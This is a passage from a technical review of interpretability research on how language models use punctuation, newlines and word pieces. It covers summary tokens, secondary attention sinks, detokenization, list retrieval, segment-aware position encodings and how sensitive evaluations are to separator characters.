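The best evidence that models read summaries from punctuation comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, are invited to a gala. The model had to predict how one of them feels, and the researchers compared its scores for "excited" and "nervous".

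In each story, a comma follows the phrase that states a person's preference, as in "John hates parties,". The researchers patched in value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences and kept all attention weights fixed. The model therefore can't respond to the change by attending elsewhere, and no effect of the patch can come from a sink gaining or losing attention.

| Patched value vectors | Change in the score difference |
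|---|---|
| Phrases and commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as all the words before them. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so its value vector must have contained information from the phrase.

The effect of patching punctuation, relative to patching the phrase before it, grew with distance. Tigges and colleagues ended each phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. A general preference for nearby tokens can't easily explain this, because the full stop is only one token closer to the end of the story than the last word of the phrase. Even the longest insertion was short, so the experiment provides little evidence about texts of thousands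 of tokens.

They also tested real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Change | Accuracy | Drop in score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction deleted at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction deleted at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Commas' hidden states replaced with their average | 81% | 17% |
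| Random directions deleted at every token | over 99% | under 1% |

The averaging test from the earlier table, shown again in the third row, clearly hurt the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the effect of sentiment on accuracy passes through the commas, since 18 points is almost half of 38. Measured by the score difference, the share is only about a quarter. The commas clearly matter by either measure, even though many of them don't follow a phrase that expresses sentiment.

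Such summaries can also form at words. In simple film reviews, GPT-2 small collected sentiment at a later occurrence of the word "movie", and in the party stories, Pythia also collected it at the repeated name near the end.

### Full stops and question marks in logic problems

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* whether punctuation alone can hold everything a model needs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer logic problems with "true", "false" or "unknown". In a typical problem, Harry is tall and tall people are round, and the model has to judge whether Harry is round. After training, the models answered 93% to 96% of new problems correctly.

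The researchers set some hidden states to zero at the output of one layer at a time. Punctuation was *necessary* at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the hidden states of full stops and question marks, and *sufficient* if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed all the others.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in the last five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

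In GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in those last five layers, which is less surprising given that it is the last token of the problem. If the model gives its answer at that position, the question mark's hidden state probably already contains the answer by the late layers. Any final token might pass the same test. The researchers tested only punctuation, so they had no comparison with problems that end in a word.

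Layer 4 of GPT-2 shows another difficulty with zeroing. Accuracy was high when the researchers zeroed every token except the question mark, but low when they zeroed only the full stops. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of the other tokens. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the restored tokens dilute the information in the question mark. Attention sinks could explain this, because tokens with zeroed hidden states all have the same key and value, so attending to them adds only a constant, much like attending to a sink. Restored tokens add varying content, which may mislead the model when the full stops are missing.

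Their swapping experiment is more informative. They replaced the hidden state of the first sentence's full stop with that of a full stop from another sentence. For example, they replaced the one after "Dave is nice" with one from after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben is purple. In GPT-2, the proportion of answers that matched the new sentence peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it was about 20% at most layers but jumped to about 60% at layer 4. The effect of swapping the first sentence but not its full stop decreased at about the same depth in both models. We would expect this pattern if the first few layers move information from the sentence into its full stop. The very large activations are also unlikely to explain it, at least in GPT-2, which has them only at the first token.

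In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models might differ because of how much text each can handle, and they say GPT-2 handles the least and Gemma the most. But they list a maximum of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and only 8,000 for Gemma. They also mention that Gemma learned from a larger model's predictions. The three models differ in size, architecture and training, so the cause remains unclear.

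### Keeping only the separators in memory

If punctuation holds good summaries, a model should be able to discard most other tokens. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct without retraining it. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues kept only those of the first three tokens, the most recent 256 and every separator (including commas, full stops and newlines). They compared this with other choices of which tokens to keep on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

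| Tokens kept, besides the first three | Share of memory used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78% |
| Last 256 and all separators | 47% | 77% |
| Last 256 and every fourth token | 49% | 73% |
| Last 380 | 48% | 71% |

Every version keeps the first three tokens, so the main sink is always available. The separators still do much better than the alternatives that use the same amount of memory. Any token can hold information about the text before it, so the comparison with every fourth token suggests that separators hold more of it, or hold it in a form that later tokens use more easily. Keeping fewer kinds of separator reduced accuracy, which was still 77% with four kinds but fell to 71% with two.

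This is good evidence that separators hold summaries, though some of their advantage could come from their position. Separators come at the ends of phrases, where most of the information about the phrase is available, while every fourth token often falls in the middle of one. Keeping the last word before each separator, instead of the separator itself, would test this. Separators may also help the model keep track of the format of the worked examples.

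Chen and colleagues also report that their method can usually retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text, even though it discards the words of that sentence. This test is weaker than it seems because, in the version they ran on Llama 3, the first two and last two layers could still attend to every token, including those in the hidden sentence.

### Newlines and the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (2025) found that, in Gemma 2 9B, the hidden states at the double newline between paragraphs contain information about the paragraph to come. The researchers generated pairs of paragraphs on known topics and took hidden states from up to ten tokens on either side of the double newline. They had the model generate text from each hidden state and measured how similar the result was to each original paragraph.

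Averaged over 20 examples, the topic of the second paragraph became clearly recognisable only at the newline. This makes sense because the newline is where the model has to predict the first word of the new paragraph. It doesn't show that later tokens get the topic by attending to the newline, since they could also get it from the new paragraph's own words. One could test this by patching a different topic into the newline after the paragraph has begun and checking whether the rest of the paragraph changes.

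### Tokens that become sinks halfway through a model

A newline can act as an attention sink and store information at the same time, as newlines in wrapped text do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A token's role can also change from layer to layer.

In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found tokens that become sinks only in the middle layers. These are often newlines or other tokens with little meaning. In DeepSeek-14B, they look ordinary until the MLP in layer 22 gives them a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Heads in later layers then attend to them heavily. They can occur anywhere in a text, including thousands of tokens from the start. Some remain sinks for only two layers and others for 22.

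The first token's share of attention is lowest in the middle layers, at about the depth where these secondary sinks appear. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the weaker main sink, but the evidence is correlational. Secondary sinks occurred in several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama, and the effect was stronger in Qwen models with additional training on mathematics.

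The MLP acts on some newlines and not on others, so something in their earlier hidden states must distinguish them. Wong and colleagues saw the two groups separate by layer 19. A newline that the MLP acts on could store a summary for the first 21 layers, pass it on to later tokens, and become a sink once the summary is no longer needed. Sun and colleagues propose a similar sequence for the delimiters with very large activations, which also look ordinary in the first layers. One could test this idea by swapping such a newline's hidden state with that of a newline that follows different text, once before layer 22 and once after it. If the idea is right, only the earlier swap should change the model's answers.

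## Do models divide text into segments, and do the boundaries change what they do?

A model can store information about the preceding text at a full stop without treating that text as a unit. Researchers have looked for more specific signs of segments, such as hidden states that represent whole words, features that track a token's position in its sentence, and signals that mark an item's place in a list. The evidence is strongest for words. For larger units, it is harder to tell whether a model responds to the boundary itself or to the punctuation and layout that usually accompany it.

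### Joining the pieces of a word

The pieces of a rare word often mean nothing by themselves. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Because of the causal mask, only the last piece can attend to all the others, so a representation of the whole word has to form at that token or a later one.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify a token and its neighbours from that token's hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers. Accuracy did not fall this way at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a representation of the whole word or name overwrites the information about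 its individual tokens.

They turned this effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q:

```
score = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)      (t from p to q;  i = −2, −1)
```

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at token t gives to the correct token at t + i. The sign is positive if that token is inside the sequence and negative if it is outside. A sequence scores high if its tokens lose information about each other but keep information about the text before it. When Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles, 45% of the sequences recovered from Llama 2 were multi-token words or named entities, compared with only 5% from Llama 3. Even in Llama 2, the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words. A drop in probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone, since it may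 only have changed form.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether a word's last token represents the whole word. They inserted the last token's hidden state into a prompt that asks Llama 2 7B to repeat a word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces of the original word 64% of the time. For 23% of words, it could not do this with the hidden state from any layer.

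Kaplan and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish real words from nonwords made by recombining pieces. It was 89% accurate on the last token's hidden state but only 61% accurate on the second-to-last token's. They conclude that the model recognises complete words and not just common sequences of pieces. However, the second-to-last token cannot attend to the last piece, so its hidden state contains less information for distinguishing a word from a nonword.

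### Attention carries the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token into two pieces, to find out which components join the pieces. They measured how well the model joined them by the cosine similarity between the last piece's hidden state and the intact word's hidden state near the end of the model. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" gives a similarity of 0.91, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" gives only 0.48.

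Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that token must come from attention to the first piece. Across thousands of such pairs, patching one component's output from the successful split into the failed split moved the final hidden state towards the successful word. Other pairs share the first piece instead, such as "fo" and "lder" against "fo" and "od".

| Output patched at the last piece, layer 1 | Pairs with different first pieces | Pairs with different last pieces |
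|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% of the gap closed | 1% |
| MLP | under 28% | 53% |

When a word is split into pieces, attention passes on the identity of the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last. Attention also moves information between ordinary words, but patching that information closed only 6% of the gap in phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% in split words. In words with more than two pieces, the middle pieces relay information from the first. The last piece's hidden state contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 in two-piece words and by layer 6 in six-piece words.

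Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models, but at different depths. RoPE models needed 1 to 5 layers, and models with learned position embeddings needed 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but did not test, that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token immediately, while the other models must first compute which token that is. This would fit GPT-2 small, whose most precise previous-token head is in layer 4. Even so, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the joining process can be seen in a model's weights without running the model on any text.

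Recognising the *end* of a word is harder, because the next token may continue it. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it does for the intact word. But when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", as if "d" were the start of "draft" rather than the end of "advanced".

### Finding words without spaces

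In ordinary text, a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it, so a model could use the space to find words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions as single characters with the word boundaries removed. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five vocabulary entries that best matched the hidden state at any character. The table shows results for a set of easy school science questions, with recovery measured at each model's best layer.

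| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Models can therefore group many of the letters correctly without being shown where words begin. Removing each recovered word's direction from the hidden states of its characters lowered accuracy substantially if the removal began in an early layer, but had little effect if it began in a later one. This suggests the models use the recovered words.

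The amount of recovery doesn't explain how much accuracy a model loses, though. Qwen recovers fewer tokens than Llama but loses far less accuracy, so it may represent words in a form the measure doesn't detect. Yang and colleagues also found that blocking attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers reduced recovery. That result is less informative, because a model has to combine the letters of a spelled-out word to read it.

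### Does a feature respond to the full stop or to the end of the sentence?

For sentences, the clearest candidates are features that track distance from a boundary. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They projected hidden states onto each feature's direction and computed the rank correlation between the result and the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They classified a feature as tracking one of these distances if the absolute value of the correlation was above 0.4.

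Features that track sentences and paragraphs were prominent before layer 10, while features that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. A correlation of 0.4 is a loose criterion, and full stops and newlines often occur together, so many features correlate with both. A feature could also correlate with distance because it responds to words that often start sentences, such as "The" or "However".

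The distance from the last full stop resets after "Dr." as well as at the end of a sentence, so a feature's correlation with that distance can't show whether the feature tracks full stops or sentence boundaries. Changing the text can distinguish between the two.

| Text | If the feature follows the mark | If it follows the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr. Lee waited" | Restarts after "Dr." | Continues |
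| A sentence whose final full stop is missing | Continues into the next sentence | Restarts |
| A paragraph with an extra newline in the middle | Restarts at the newline | Continues |

In Sun and colleagues' example of the test in the last row, a paragraph feature in layer 5 ignored newlines they had added only for formatting, so it seems to track paragraphs rather than newlines. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but it concerns one feature and doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on it. It also doesn't settle the question for full stops. In the missing-full-stop test, a capital letter could still mark the new sentence, so the text would need to be in lower case too.

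A feature that responds to several different marks may also represent the boundary they share. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) reports one feature in the small model SmolLM2 that is active at full stops and ellipses, another for various sentence-boundary markers, and others for list markers. But a language model wrote these feature descriptions from the 16 texts on which each feature was most active, so they may miss cases where a feature responds to the same mark inside a sentence.

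### Retrieving an item from a list

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways to find the answer. A positional mechanism determines that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves that pair's food or drink. A lexical mechanism looks for the item that goes with "Tim". In a reflexive mechanism, the model has already retrieved a pointer to "tea" and follows it.

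The pointer seems redundant here, but the causal mask makes it necessary for answering "Who loves tea?" The hidden state at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, so a search for "tea" can't match that state. The model has to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of another prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original prompt. The other prompt was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. Each mechanism would then produce a different answer from the original list.

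| Mechanism | Information in the patched state | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect | None that matters | tea |

"Pie" could also appear because the patched state already contains the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which isn't in the original list. Patching at the same layer didn't produce "cod", as we would expect if the state held only a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can give an answer that isn't in the list.

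### Why the middle of a list is difficult

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers when the patched state indicated the first or last group. When the state indicated a middle group, the mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the position signal was present but imprecise. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

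Gur-Arieh and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with a formula that gives a score to each group i:

```
score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²)  +  w_lex · [i = L]  +  w_ref · [i = R]
```

P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on where P is in the list. The groups next to P get 14% of the peak score when σ is 0.5 and 95% when σ is 3, at which point the positional signal can hardly distinguish them from P. The lexical and reflexive terms each support a single group, so the model can find the right item even when σ is large.

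They compared the formula's predictions with Gemma's probabilities for the 20 groups, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Each group had three entities, and the question could ask for any of them.

| Version | First entity requested | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
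| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The pointer matters most for the first entity, as the causal mask requires, and word matching matters most for the third. These numbers measure how closely the formula matches the model's behavior, not how often the model answers correctly. In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms indicate the same group, so a weak positional signal does not necessarily cause an error.

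The researchers fitted σ to the data, so the formula describes the weakness in the middle without explaining it. The weakness may arise because the model can locate items by counting from either end of the list, and both counts become less precise with distance. Middle items would then be far from both ends. With 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and remained stronger in the second half. Matching by words also weakened, which may help explain why models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

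It is also uncertain whether the model counts items, because later items in these lists are also further along in tokens, even with filler text. Patching a position from a list with long gaps into one with short gaps would show whether the model uses item number or token distance.

### Position encodings that count segments

Some designers have tried to supply counts of larger units directly. In CoPE, short for contextual position encoding, each head learns which tokens to count. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, define a gate between 0 and 1 for each earlier token and add up the gates:

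```
gate        gᵢⱼ = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)
position    pᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ + gᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + gᵢᵢ
```

If every gate is 1, the position is the token distance plus one. If only full stops have a gate of 1, it is a count of sentences. In "The ferry was late. We waited on the pier. It rained.", the positions as measured from "rained" are then:

| Token | CoPE position |
|---|---|
| It | 0 |
| pier | 1 |
| We | 1 |
| late | 2 |

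In CoPE, a head can attend to the previous sentence by giving the most weight to position 1, however long the sentence is. Since positions can be fractions, CoPE interpolates between the learned vectors for the neighbouring whole numbers. It also needs very small gates on tokens it should not count, because a gate of 0.01 on each of 1,000 such tokens would add ten sentences to the count.

Golovneva and colleagues explain why a single head with an ordinary relative encoding struggles to find the most recent token of a certain kind. Suppose the head adds 10 points to the attention score of each token of that kind, and must subtract half a point per token of distance to favor the most recent one. A matching token more than 20 places back then scores lower than the current token, even if the current token is of the wrong kind.

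They tested small models on two tasks where this matters. In the flip-flop task, the model reads a series of bits marked "write" or "ignore" and has to return the last bit marked "write". In selective copying, it has to copy a sequence without the blanks. The table gives error rates.

| Encoding | Flip-flop, longer gaps than in training | Copying, as in training | Copying, twice as many blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
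| Absolute | 21.7% | 16.9% | 85.2% |
| RoPE | 20.3% | 40.1% | 100% |
| CoPE | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |

CoPE can solve the copying task by counting only non-blank tokens, because the next token to copy is always 256 non-blank tokens back. Golovneva and colleagues chose tasks that reward this kind of count, so the results don't show that large language models lack such a count. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count shows that a trained model can combine several heads to measure distance from a delimiter. CoPE also lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text and code, which suggests that such counts help somewhat with ordinary prediction.

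*Two Stones Hit One Bird* (2024) introduces bilevel encoding, which instead gives each token an absolute position within its segment and a relative position between segments. In the ferry example, "waited" is the second token of the second sentence. A longer text has more sentences, but they aren't usually longer, so the positions within sentences stay in the range seen during training. The paper reports better performance on texts longer than those in training. However, the method requires text with clear boundaries, and a rule that split at every full stop would wrongly start a new segment after "Dr."

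A model can also learn where to put the boundaries. *SOMBRERO* (2026) compares two models that read raw bytes and group them into segments. In English and German, its own model tends to place boundaries at spaces, while an earlier model, H-Net, tends to place them at the first letter of a word. Word boundaries are therefore useful enough that models learn to find them without a tokenizer, although the comparison is based on inspecting examples.

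### Adding a marker after every sentence

If sentence boundaries help a model organise a text, making them more obvious might improve its answers. Liu, Li and Xu (*Think in Sentences*, 2026) inserted a short tag after every sentence in the prompt, including those in the worked examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions that require reasoning about a paragraph (DROP).

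| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +5.5 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | +4.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.2 | +1.8 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +4.0 |

Tags helped most when they were placed between sentences. The same number of tags in random places helped only slightly. Tags at fixed intervals did harm when they were 4 or 8 tokens apart and worked best at 32 to 64 tokens, close to the usual sentence length. Distinctive tags worked consistently, while extra full stops and newlines gave mixed results and ordinary words such as "and" often lowered accuracy.

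Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on text with a special marker after each sentence. They compared it with one version trained on the same text without markers and another trained with ten meaningless "pause" tokens.

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 59.0% | 72.5% | 48.5% |
| Pause tokens | 56.1% | 75.4% | 56.0% |
| Sentence markers | 60.1% | 74.9% | 54.3% |
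| Sentence markers in training, but not in the test input | – | 71.4% | 50.9% |

In the last row, the gain disappeared entirely on GSM8K, and only about 40% of it remained on DROP. Most of it should have remained if training had mainly taught the model to recognise sentences, so the model depends heavily on the format it learned. Pause tokens, which mark no boundaries, did better than sentence markers on both tasks, so part of the benefit may come from having extra tokens to compute with. Sentence markers had the advantage of not lowering accuracy on MMLU.

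The attention results do little to distinguish between these explanations. The last token of a sentence attended much more to the markers than to full stops or to the average token. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the markers help the model organise the text, but attention sinks also receive heavy attention.

### One character between examples

Many evaluations show a model several solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters between the examples and changed nothing else. The results on MMLU varied widely.

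| Model | Best | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% |

The gap between the best and worst scores exaggerates the usual effect, because one unusual character can determine it. GPT-4o scores about four standard deviations below its average with a question mark, and Llama 3.1 8B scores more than three above its average with a newline. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less sensitive.

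Every character in this experiment marks the same boundary in the same place, so the differences in results suggest that models respond to what a character usually means, not just to a consistent boundary. Newlines often separate examples in training text, while a question mark normally ends a question and might seem to belong to the text around it. The "@@" that disrupted Haiku's line count also has a meaning from another setting.

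Telling the model which character separates the examples often helped. On a set of common-sense questions, it raised average accuracy from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52.2% to 77.8% for the 70B version. Qwen2.5 7B gained only 1.5 points on those questions but 14.2 on MMLU. These gains suggest that part of the problem was failing to recognise the separator. But the added sentence also describes the prompt as containing multiple-choice questions with answers, so it may help by clarifying the task. Testing the same sentence with the wrong character named would distinguish these explanations.

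Su and colleagues looked for the cause in a task where the model finds a key in a list and returns its value. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct key's score relative to the other keys was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces. The researchers call this an attention score, but they computed it by feature ablation, which normally measures how much removing part of the input changes the output. The result therefore shows that the correct key had more influence on the answer, but not which attention heads were responsible or whether they used the newline as a boundary.
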